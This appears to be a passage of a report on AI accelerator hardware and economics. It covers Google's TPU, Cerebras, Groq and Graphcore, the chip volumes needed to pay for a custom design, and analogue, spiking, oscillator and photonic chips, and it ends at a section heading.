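The 49 percent a year is almost the same as the 48 percent that Thompson and Spanuth found for general-purpose processors in 2000–2004. In their model, a specialised chip needs far higher sales to pay for itself at that rate than at 8 percent. The slowdown in general-purpose processors helped specialised chips such as the GPU, but it does little for a company trying to replace the GPU.

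The two figures measure different things. The older one comes from a government price index for processors and is not adjusted for general inflation. Epoch AI's figure is adjusted, and without the adjustment it is 45 percent. Epoch AI uses peak performance, which real programs seldom reach, and its average also rises when buyers switch to cheaper chips. It values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, so a shift towards them looks like technical progress. On the other hand, it leaves out most of the benefit of computing with shorter numbers and keeps one price for most chips even if sellers later cut it.

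In 2000–2004, each new manufacturing process still made transistors faster and cheaper, which mainly helped companies that sold enough chips to adopt it immediately. Much of the recent gain in AI chips has instead come from matrix units, lower-precision arithmetic and larger packages. A rival architecture built on the standard process can use all three if its maker can get the packaging and memory.

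## Google's TPU, Cerebras and Groq: new architectures on the standard process

Google has run its own AI processor in its data centres since 2015, and in 2026 it is selling the chip to some of Nvidia's largest customers. Several start-ups have also designed new architectures for AI. Cerebras sells a processor the size of a wafer, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in 2025, and Graphcore sold very little before a larger company bought it. Ordinary foundries make all these chips from standard silicon transistors, so none of the companies had to develop its own manufacturing process.

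### The first TPU

Google considered special chips for its data centres as early as 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013. Google had begun to use neural networks for speech recognition, and it projected that if people each used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It started an urgent project to build a chip for inference (running a trained network) with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. It bought GPUs for training.

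The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) was in use in data centres 15 months later. To save time, the engineers made it an add-on card for existing servers, had the server send it instructions, and left out circuits for skipping zeros. They also used a 28 nm process that was already several years old. Thompson and Spanuth cite estimates that the project cost tens of millions of dollars.

Software was a small obstacle. Six programs made up 95 percent of Google's neural-network inference, and they totaled about 5,600 lines of code. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting all six would have cost about $62,000. Google also had to write a compiler and drivers, but its programmers already used its TensorFlow framework, so most of their code could stay the same.

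### How a systolic array multiplies

The TPU uses a systolic array to save energy on fetching data. In this design, which dates from the late 1970s, each number is read once and then passes through many multipliers. The first TPU's array was a grid of 256 by 256 cells.

1. Each cell loads one of the network's weights and keeps it.
2. The inputs enter from the left, one for each row. Each row starts one clock cycle after the row above.
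3. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the product to the total arriving from the cell above. It then passes the new total down and the input to the right.
4. A finished total leaves the bottom of each column. It is the weighted sum that the network needs for one output.

In a two-by-two grid of cells, for example, inputs of 1 and 10 should give outputs of 1 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 and 1 × 3 + 10 × 5 = 53.

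| Cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | | | |
| 2 | | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 | |
| 3 | | | | 3 + 10 × 5 = 53 |

The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind, so the empty cells soon fill. In the full array, 65,536 cells multiply every cycle while the chip reads only 256 new inputs. At 700 megahertz, that gives a peak of 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Because the array needs few instructions, control circuits take up only 2 percent of the chip.

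### The TPU against the chips of 2015

On Google's own programs, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Part of this gain came from using 8-bit integers, which the K80 had no fast way to handle. The K80 peaked at 2.8 trillion operations a second, and Google ran it without its faster clock setting because using that setting would have meant fitting fewer cards in each server. The TPU's large lead over GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic was brief. Nvidia's P40 of 2016 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the TPU's peak, and Nvidia added its own matrix units a year later.

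The TPU's memory also limited its speed. To keep the array busy, a program had to do about 1,350 multiplications for each byte of weights it fetched. The programs that made up most of the TPU's work did 200 or fewer, so they could reach at most 15 percent of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have run three times as fast in practice with the K80's faster type of memory. Most of Google's later data-centre TPUs use HBM, so Google now competes with GPU makers for the same scarce memory.

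### From Google's servers to outside customers

In 2017 Google introduced a TPU that could also train networks, and in 2018 it began renting TPUs to cloud customers, but it used most of them itself. Patel, Xie and Nishball report in *TPUv7* (2025) that the sixth generation doubled the peak speed of its predecessor on the same process, with a similar area of silicon and less power, mainly by enlarging the arrays from 128 by 128 cells to 256 by 256. The seventh generation, TPU v7, came within about 10 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's GB200 but became generally available a year after it.

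In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would buy 400,000 in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for $42 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, sells the racks.

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Broadcom has also begun shipping the eighth-generation TPU 8i. Its chief executive says the 8i at least matches Nvidia's latest GPU, Vera Rubin (CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*), though Broadcom profits from every TPU sold. Google used to introduce a new TPU every two years and now produces two in one year (Peddie, 2026, *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*).

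Meta runs TPUs in its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. *Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them. It also reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments are tied to TPUs. Google still keeps most of its TPUs for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*).

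The TPU took about two years to reach its first user and twelve to become a serious product for outside buyers. Google could wait because its own search, advertising and translation services needed enough chips to justify the cost of each new design, an advantage no start-up has.

### How much better value is a TPU?

In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.88 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.33 times. The TPU therefore offers about 2.5 times as much per dollar as the GB300, but this comparison uses Google's own cost for the TPU and Nvidia's selling price for the GB300.

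Nvidia charges about $37,000 for a B200, the GPU in the GB200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* allows a comparison with Google's TPU based on what each chip costs its designer. On that basis, the B200, at $6,400, would offer 1.7 times the performance per dollar of the TPU v6e, at $4,059. The TPU figure includes Broadcom's margin, so the comparison slightly favors Nvidia. Still, most of the TPU's advantage in Epoch AI's data comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit, not from the systolic array. The v6e also has only two stacks of HBM, compared with the GB300's eight, which makes large models harder to run on it.

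Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU v7 costs Google 44 percent less to own and run than a GB200, including electricity, and that an outside customer who rents one pays up to 30 percent less. Allowing for the TPU's 10 percent lower peak speed, Google gets about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar, and the customer gets up to about 1.3 times as much. The customer's gain matters on a $10 billion budget, but a small company could lose it through poorly tuned software.

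Customers can also benefit from TPUs without using them. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia systems before it had installed any TPUs, because it had a credible alternative. They think Nvidia invests in such customers instead of openly cutting prices.

### Cerebras and the processor as large as a wafer

Chipmakers normally saw a wafer into many chips, and companies that need more computing power connect several chips with wiring that is slower than the wiring within a chip. Andrew Feldman and four colleagues founded Cerebras in 2015 to leave the wafer whole. The company's 2024 chip, the WSE-3, is made on TSMC's 5 nm process and covers 46,225 square millimetres, more than fifty times the largest area a scanner can print at once. TSMC prints the same pattern repeatedly across the wafer and adds wires across the strips where a saw would otherwise cut.

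The obvious problem is defects. If a wafer has one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, a processor of this size will have about 46, and the chance of it having none is e^(−46), or effectively zero. Cerebras therefore divides the wafer into about 970,000 tiny cores, each covering about 0.05 square millimetres, and promises customers only 900,000. A defect usually disables one core, so 46 defects waste little more than 2 square millimetres. The wires between cores form a grid with spare links, and Cerebras configures each wafer to route data around the faulty cores. Nvidia also sells GPUs with some blocks switched off, but its blocks are about a hundred times larger.

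Gene Amdahl, who had led the design of IBM's most successful mainframes, tried something similar at Trilogy Systems, which he founded in 1980. Trilogy raised about $230 million to build a mainframe from chips more than 6 centimetres across, when ordinary ones were about 6 millimetres. The chips' circuits were irregular, so one part could not easily replace another. Trilogy instead made three copies of each piece of logic and used the majority output, which tripled the area and power needed for the same work. It used bipolar transistors, which run hot, and a single chip gave off around a kilowatt. The layers of wiring also tended to separate, and storm damage delayed the company's new fab. Trilogy gave up on the computer in 1984.

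Cerebras had two advantages over Trilogy. Neural networks can run on hundreds of thousands of identical cores, so Cerebras needed to set aside only about 7 percent of its cores as spares. It also bought wafers made on a mature TSMC process, whereas Trilogy had to develop its architecture and its manufacturing at the same time. Cerebras still had to solve other problems, such as cooling a processor that draws more than 15 kilowatts.

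Cerebras showed its first processor in 2019. Its revenue was only $25 million in 2022 and $79 million in 2023, and 83 percent of the 2023 total came from one customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi. Demand changed when companies began to pay for fast answers from large AI models. For each new token, a chip has to read essentially all the weights in use, and Cerebras's on-chip SRAM is thousands of times as fast to read as a GPU's HBM.

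Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $210.8 million. Cloud services brought in $141.9 million, 265 percent more than a year earlier, while hardware sales fell (24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026)). The company expects revenue of $940–960 million for the year, before deducting the cost of share rights it gives to large customers. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a $26 billion order backlog, much of it from OpenAI, and new agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. The backlog is about 27 times this year's expected revenue, so Cerebras depends heavily on its ability to expand and on OpenAI's ability to pay.

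Cerebras is also far less profitable than Nvidia. Its gross margin was 20 percent that quarter, and its operating expenses of $266 million exceeded its revenue, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Newer processes will not help much with memory, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. When Cerebras moved from 7 nm to 5 nm, the number of transistors rose by about half, but on-chip memory rose only from 40 to 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights of 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes, which would take the on-chip memory of 12 wafers.

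### Groq and its deal with Nvidia

Jonathan Ross, one of the designers of the first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq's chips also keep a model's weights in SRAM, but they are ordinary in size, so the company connects hundreds of them.

While a program runs, an ordinary processor chooses which task goes next and checks whether the numbers it needs are already in its cache. The time each step takes therefore varies, and a chip waiting for data from another may sit idle. Groq removed the circuits that do this work. Its compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) schedules every calculation and every movement of data, even between chips, for an exact clock cycle before the program runs. This suits neural networks because they usually do the same calculations whatever the input. The first TPU used a simpler version of the same idea, which Jouppi and colleagues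 credit with making response times more predictable.

Groq struggled to sell chips at first. In 2023, seven years after its founding, its revenue was reportedly $3.4 million. It opened a public cloud service in 2024, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to expand its use there. That December, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and hired Ross and the company's president (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

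Nvidia wanted Groq's technology because its own systems could not produce tokens fast enough for some customers. Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said GPUs connected by the company's network could not reach 1,000 tokens a second for one user. Each Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and can read it at 150 terabytes a second, so it could read the full contents in about 3 microseconds. A model with 31 billion 8-bit weights takes up 31 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 9 milliseconds to read those weights, which limits it to roughly 108 tokens a second for one user. But Groq needs at least 62 chips to hold the same model. A GPU can also serve many users each time it reads the weights, so it is often cheaper per token, even though each user waits longer.

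Nvidia now combines its Vera Rubin GPUs, which process the user's long input, with up to 256 Groq chips in a rack, which help generate the reply. In a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the system generated 3,400 tokens a second with a model of 31 billion weights. It entered full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first customer. Nvidia's deal with Groq was then only eight months old, but Groq had been preparing a chip on Samsung's 4 nm process since 2023.

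Former Groq engineers have sued the company's board, alleging that it kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Groq is no longer an independent challenger, and it now plans to use Nvidia's version of Groq's technology.

### Graphcore and the time to reach customers

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, had a similar idea. Its processor had more than a thousand cores, each with its own SRAM, and went on sale in 2018. Investors put in about $700 million and valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it lost $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million.

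Graphcore's second chip had 900 megabytes of SRAM, more than a Groq 3 has today, so the amount of memory does not explain the company's failure. Graphcore mainly offered an alternative to GPUs for training, where customers had the most software to adapt and little reason to pay extra for quick replies. Large language models then outgrew the chip's SRAM, and Graphcore's systems had to fetch the rest of the model from slow external memory. The market for fast replies, where Groq and Cerebras later did well, hardly existed before 2023.

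| | TPU | Cerebras | Groq | Graphcore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2016 |
| First chip in use or on sale | 2015 | 2019 | about 2020 | 2018 |
| First substantial sales or use | 2015 inside Google, 2025 outside | 2023 | 2024–2025 | None |
| Main customers | Google, Anthropic | G42, then OpenAI | Saudi Arabia, then Nvidia as licensee | Small trials |
| Position in late 2026 | About 800,000 chips a quarter | Nearly $1 billion a year | Technology in Nvidia's systems | Part of SoftBank |

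Designing and making a first chip took these companies two to four years. Finding many customers took the start-ups another four years or more.

### How many chips pay for a design?

Thompson and Spanuth's formula for when a specialised chip pays also applies to a new AI chip competing with a GPU. The GPU takes the place of the general-purpose processor and improves by 49 percent a year. If the fixed cost is $500 million, each chip costs $5,000 to produce and buyers replace their GPUs every four years, a chip twice as fast as the GPU pays for itself at about 174,000 units, and one ten times as fast at about 28,000.

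The fixed cost is uncertain. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* also assumes $500 million, and a widely quoted estimate from the consultancy IBS is about $540 million for a 5 nm design, including software and testing. The replacement time is realistic, since Patel and colleagues give GPUs a useful life of four to five years. Epoch AI's estimate for a B200 is a reasonable guide to production cost, though it covers only the chip, its memory and its module, and memory has become more expensive since.

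The formula's assumptions about profit do not fit this market. It sets a GPU's price at twice its production cost, but Nvidia charges nearly six times what a B200 costs to make. A company that makes a chip for its own use adds no profit.

| Cost of making either chip | Price of the GPU | Chips needed if twice as fast | Chips needed if ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 174,000 | 28,000 |
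| $6,400 | $12,800 | 136,000 | 22,000 |
| $6,400 | $37,000 | 22,000 | 6,500 |

At Nvidia's actual price, a chip with a twofold gain breaks even at about a sixth of the volume it would otherwise need. This explains why so many large buyers now design their own chips. OpenAI's first chip began shipping in 2026.

A company that can avoid Nvidia's margin can save money with its own chip, even a slower one. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Google $11,737 and does 92 percent of the work of a B200. The same work on B200s costs about $34,100. If both chips last four years, each TPU saves about $22,400, and a $500 million design pays for itself after about 22,000 chips. Broadcom now ships that many TPUs in less than three days. If software and failed designs raised the fixed cost to $2 billion, Google would need about 89,000 chips to recover it.

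Delays are more dangerous than high design costs. The table assumes that Nvidia's performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year.

| Years behind the B200 | Cost of the same work on Nvidia's chips | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $34,100 | $22,400 | 22,000 |
| 1 | $22,900 | $11,200 | 45,000 |
| 2 | $15,400 | $3,600 | 137,000 |
| 3 | $10,300 | None | Never pays |

If Nvidia halved the price of a B200, an on-time TPU v7 would need about 94,000 sales. That is still easy for Google but hard for a company with less internal demand.

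Designing a chip is financially harder for a start-up than for a large buyer. The start-up's prices have to cover its sales staff, software and next design, and it pays for the first design years before any revenue arrives. Cerebras's operating expenses in a single quarter equal about half the cost of a $500 million design.

### Designing for older nodes

Companies can lower the fixed cost by using an older process. IBS's estimates of this cost rise from about $100 million at 16 nm to $540 million at 5 nm. Thompson and Spanuth reported a smaller gap between old and new processes in 2018. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues for specialised AI chips at 12 nm. Groq's first chip used a 14 nm process, and the TPU beat Intel's processor in 2015 although Intel's used a more advanced process.

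However, older transistors use more energy. A B200 draws about 1.2 kilowatts, which over four years of continuous use costs about $3,400 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a 12 nm chip does the same work with twice the electricity but costs $400 million less to design. At about 120,000 chips, the extra electricity would cost as much as the design saving. Below that volume, the older process may be the better choice, especially while 3 nm wafers are scarce.

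However, a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity could run only half as many of these chips. Patel and colleagues say power is the main limit on how fast Google can install TPUs, so for the largest buyers the lost capacity would matter far more than the electricity bill.

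## Analogue, brain-inspired and photonic chips: how far they have got

The TPU, Cerebras's wafer and Groq's chips arrange their circuits in new ways, but they still multiply numbers digitally, with transistors that switch between 0 and 1. Other designers want to save energy by changing how chips multiply. Analogue chips multiply with electric currents, photonic chips use light, and some brain-inspired chips replace multiplication with short pulses. Their developers advertise hundredfold or thousandfold energy savings. Measured savings have been much smaller, and most were measured on small models.

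### Multiplying with a resistor

A digital chip spends much of its energy fetching a network's weights from memory, whereas an analogue in-memory chip computes with them where they are stored. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The cells form a grid, and *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* explains how the grid multiplies inputs by weights. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals its voltage times its conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law the currents flowing into the same column wire add up.

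Suppose the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts and the two cells in a column have conductances of 20 and 40 microsiemens. The cells pass 2 and 8 microamperes, so the column's wire carries 10 microamperes, which is the weighted sum. All the columns do this at once. For negative weights, the chip uses a second column and subtracts its current.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert each input into a voltage or a timed pulse, and each output current back into a number. A grid with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications for 1,024 conversions, or 256 per conversion. Small grids do far fewer multiplications per conversion. Each extra bit of precision also at least doubles the energy a typical converter needs. Mythic, an American start-up, put nearly 20,000 output converters on its first chip to reach 25 trillion operations a second, according to its investor's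 *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall*.

Analogue circuits also accumulate errors. A digital circuit treats any voltage close to 1 as exactly 1, which removes small disturbances at every step. In an analogue grid, a cell whose conductance is 3 percent too high makes its product 3 percent too large.

### IBM's measured results

In the most substantial test so far, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran a standard speech transcription network with 45 million weights on five analogue IBM chips (*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*). The chips got 9.3 percent of words wrong, compared with 7.5 percent for the same network in ordinary software. In a slightly less accurate setup, the error rate rose by 0.4 percentage points within a week as the conductances drifted.

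Engineers measure efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A single grid on IBM's chip reached 20 TOPS/W. Moving data between grids, leaving some grids unused and doing the remaining work digitally reduced that to 6.9. The effect of the digital work is an estimate, because the chip had no digital processor and an outside computer did that work.

Ambrogio and colleagues calculate that such a system would be 14 times as efficient as the best entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The real advantage is probably smaller, because MLPerf measures the power of a complete server, whereas IBM counted only its chips and an estimate for the digital circuits. Digital chips have also improved since. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 4 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers, although a GPU falls far below its peak when it waits for weights to arrive from memory.

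An outside foundry made the transistors for IBM's chip at 14 nm. IBM then added the memory cells in the wiring layers above them, using the same kind of phase-change alloy as Optane. The chip still used silicon transistors, so making the memory cells added a step to the standard process.

Capacity is a more serious obstacle than manufacturing. Phase-change cells wear out and are slow to write, so the chips have to hold the entire network before it starts to run. Each IBM chip holds at most 18 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 56,000 chips.

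IBM and the memory maker Micron have since stored weights much more densely. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a 14 nm logic chip to a wafer of stacked flash memory and stored 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than 70 times the density of the speech chip. On CIFAR-10, a test in which a network sorts small photographs into ten categories, the hardware was 96.0 percent accurate, compared with 96.4 percent in software. With 100 categories, the gap grew from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

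That density is less exceptional beside digital chips. Cerebras's wafer holds about 1.9 million 4-bit weights per square millimetre in ordinary SRAM. But the flash cells take up only a twentieth of the area Narayanan and colleagues count, and converters and control circuits fill the rest, so the density could rise a lot. Precision may be harder to improve. The hardware was about as accurate as a digital circuit with 3-bit to 4-bit weights, whereas the speech network needed at least 5.4 bits unless it was retrained to tolerate errors. The prototype's efficiency was 4.2 TOPS/W, no better than the B200's peak.

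### TetraMem, Mythic and EnCharge

Start-ups quote higher figures than IBM, but these are usually targets or apply to only part of a chip.

| Chip | Advertised efficiency, TOPS/W | Figure closest to a complete chip |
|---|---|---|
| TetraMem MLX300 | 50–80 or more (target) | None published |
| Mythic | 120 | 5.2 for the first chip's analogue grids |
| EnCharge EN100 | 150 for matrix multiplication | 24, from the company's specifications |

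TetraMem of California uses resistive memory (RRAM), in which a voltage changes the conductance of a very thin oxide layer by moving oxygen atoms within it. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* describes a cell of aluminium oxide and hafnium oxide between metal electrodes, built above the transistors. The company taped out its 12 nm MLX300 in October 2026. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights. No finished chip was available to test at that point, so the efficiency figure is only a target.

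TetraMem's previous chip, the MLX200, has passed its first tests. TetraMem says it was made on a commercial 22 nm TSMC process and that evaluation kits are due in the second half of 2026. The company aims it at voice processing, wearable devices and always-on sensors, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026). These uses suit a small analogue chip because their neural networks fit on it and battery power is limited. Even a modest language model of 7 billion weights would fill about 110 MLX300s. Another chip, which TetraMem built with SK hynix and the University of Southern California, showed promising efficiency but not its full potential, according to Shilov's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (2026).

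Mythic stores its weights in flash memory. It was founded in 2012 and ran out of money in 2022, then recovered and raised $125 million in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025)). Its first chip, made at 40 nm, detected people's poses in video. Its next chip is due in 2027 and will use flash technology that Silicon Storage Technology already licenses to chipmakers (Microchip's *Mythic selects memBrain technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026)).

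On its website, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, Mythic claims 100 times a GPU's performance per watt for a whole system. Its chief executive told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the analogue part can only multiply matrices, which is about 95 percent of the work. If the other 5 percent takes 5 percent of the energy and does not improve, the total saving cannot exceed 20-fold, even if the multiplication uses no energy. If the multiplication uses a hundredth of the energy it did before, the total saving is about 17-fold. Mythic therefore also needs a much better digital processor. In January 2026 it bought Videantis, a German company that designs digital processors.

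EnCharge, which grew out of research at Princeton University, designs chips that compute by adding up electric charge on small capacitors, so they need no new memory materials. Any standard foundry can make the capacitors, and their accuracy depends mainly on their size and shape. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, attributes the gap between 150 and 24 TOPS/W to the power that memory, control and data movement use in the complete chip. If a language model's weights have to come from the card's separate memory, they arrive at no more than 68 gigabytes a second, which limits a 7-billion-weight model to about 10 tokens a second. EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 but had published no price, shipments or benchmarks by November 2026.

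The Chinese company Anatrix uses an analogue circuit to solve matrix equations rather than multiply matrices. Once the circuit settles, its voltages give the answer. The company's AX100 chip solved one equation in under 100 nanoseconds and can be made on mature production lines, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The chip is better suited to training, robot control and radio signals than to running trained networks, because running them is mostly multiplication.

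### Chips that compute with spikes

Nerve cells communicate in brief pulses called spikes. In a spiking chip, an artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and signals of 4, 3 and 5 arrive, the neuron sends a spike after the third and starts again. A neuron that receives nothing uses almost no energy, so spiking chips should save the most energy when few signals arrive.

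IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 5.4 billion transistors, and Samsung made it on a standard 28 nm process. The chip picked out people and vehicles in live video on about 65 milliwatts, less than a thousandth of what a GPU draws. In 2016 IBM reported accuracy of 83 percent on the CIFAR-10 image recognition test with one chip and 89 percent with eight, while ordinary networks of the time exceeded 90 percent.

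Intel followed with Loihi, first made on its 14 nm process. In 2018 the company Applied Brain Research tested it on recognising a spoken keyword. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, compared with 1.5 for a small digital AI chip and 30 for a GPU. The small chip, which used more than five times as much energy as Loihi, is the fairer comparison, because the GPU handled one recording at a time, which wastes most of its capacity.

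A 2021 survey by Intel's researchers found that Loihi had little or no benefit for conventional networks, which are what most customers run, but made very large savings on some problems with sparse activity or feedback. A conventional network sends precise numbers between most of its neurons at every step. A spiking chip that represents a number from 0 to 255 by counting spikes may need 255 spikes to send it, while a digital chip needs eight bits.

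In 2024 Intel delivered a system with 1,152 second-generation Loihi chips to Sandia National Laboratories, so it can make many of them. Intel has supplied Loihi mainly to researchers. To sell in volume, the chip would need an important task that suits spiking neural networks, along with software and trained networks for that task.

IBM's next design, NorthPole, from 2023, abandoned spikes. It does ordinary 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit arithmetic and keeps all its weights in SRAM next to the computing units. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made on a similar 12 nm process. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and produced each token in less than a millisecond.

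These are the best measured results of any brain-inspired chip, but they come from an architecture much like Groq's. NorthPole also has the same memory limit. Each chip has 192 megabytes for weights, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 2,600 chips.

### Unconventional AI's oscillators

Unconventional AI, a start-up that raised $475 million in December 2025, wants to compute with oscillators, circuits that produce a regular pulse. When oscillators are connected, each one changes the timing of the others. Unconventional's *Un-0* uses a standard description of this process, the Kuramoto model. In its basic form, the phase θ of oscillator *i* (its position in its cycle) changes at the rate

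dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij · sin(θ_j − θ_i).

Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed and K_ij is the strength of its connection to oscillator *j*. A positive K_ij makes an oscillator that lags behind its neighbour speed up until they beat together, while a negative one makes them settle into opposite rhythms. The connections therefore act as a network's weights, and the oscillators do the calculation physically as their phases settle. *Computing with oscillators from theoretical underpinnings to applications and demonstrators* (Todri-Sanial, Delacour and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier circuits that used this effect to recognise patterns and solve optimisation problems.

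The company released Un-0, an image generator, in June 2026. The model starts its oscillators at random phases, lets them interact, and decodes their final phases into a picture. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, explains that it runs entirely in simulation, with 1,024 to 16,384 virtual oscillators. Un-0's largest images are 64 pixels square, and Stable Diffusion's usual ones have at least 64 times as many pixels. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* is therefore generous in reporting that Un-0's results are on a par with established systems such as Stable Diffusion.

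Un-0 is good evidence that coupled oscillators can generate images, but it doesn't show that they would deliver the thousandfold energy saving the company hopes for. It is a simulation, which leaves out noise, differences between components and the power needed to read the result. A simulation also needs no physical wiring. If each of 16,384 oscillators influenced all the others, a chip would need about 134 million connections, so the physical version will probably have to use far fewer.

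Unconventional AI has moved quickly since June. It has made one test chip and nearly finished a second, according to KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, but it has published no measurements from them. In October 2026 it bought NeuReality, which had developed several conventional AI chips, to get about 40 people experienced in finishing products. It originally planned three years of research and five years to a product.

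### Multiplying with light

A photonic chip guides laser light along strips of silicon called waveguides. To multiply, it can use an interferometer, which splits a beam in two, delays one half and joins them again. Where the waves line up they reinforce each other, and where they are opposed they cancel. With a delay of φ, measured as an angle, the brightness that comes out is

output = input × (1 + cos φ)/2.

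A delay of 60 degrees multiplies the input by 0.75, and a delay of 180 degrees multiplies it by zero. A detector that receives several beams adds them up. The light itself loses little energy on the way. Beams of different colours can pass through the same circuit at once, each used for a separate calculation.

In 2017 a group at MIT used 56 interferometers on a silicon chip to recognise spoken vowels. The chip was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary computer running the same neural network, and it needed a computer to do the steps between the network's layers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* credits this work with reviving interest in photonic computing.

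The best demonstration since then came in 2025 from Lightmatter, an American company founded by one of the MIT researchers. Its processor combined photonic and electronic chips in one package and ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of digital chips. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 TOPS/W, compared with about 2 for the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. This gave customers no reason to switch, although some of the difference arose because Lightmatter's electronic chips were made with an older process.

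Most of the power a photonic chip uses goes into its electronics. Springer Nature Communities' *AI-on-Chip Systems* explains that there is no practical optical memory, so the chip has to fetch data from electronic memory, convert it to light and convert the results back into electronic signals. In many prototypes, these conversions use at least as much power as the optical calculation. Published comparisons sometimes also leave out the laser's power use, one researcher told Quanta Magazine.

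As with analogue memory, a larger grid does more multiplications per conversion. But photonic parts cannot shrink much, because the infrared light they use has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres inside silicon and leaks out of a waveguide much narrower than that. A ring-shaped waveguide that selects one colour is about 10 micrometres across. A 3 nm process fits more than 20,000 transistors in the same area, enough for around ten 8-bit multipliers. Interferometers are larger than the rings, at 100 by 30 micrometres each. A grid for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs about a million of them, which would cover 3,000 square millimetres, more than three times the area of the largest chip a scanner can print.

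Temperature also causes problems because it changes the speed of light in silicon. Warming a ring by one degree shifts the colour it selects by about 0.07 nanometres. A typical ring responds to a band only about 0.15 nanometres wide, so a change of two degrees can make it miss its intended colour. Designers add tiny heaters to keep each ring tuned, and these use power even when the chip is idle.

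Peter McMahon's group at Cornell simulated future optical computers and found that, within about ten years, a large enough one could run some AI models more than 1,000 times as efficiently as electronics. A nearer-term use is processing signals that are already waves, such as radio. Quanta Magazine describes a photonic circuit that separates overlapping radio transmissions in under 15 trillionths of a second, using less than a seventieth of the power an electronic system would need.

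### Why links came first

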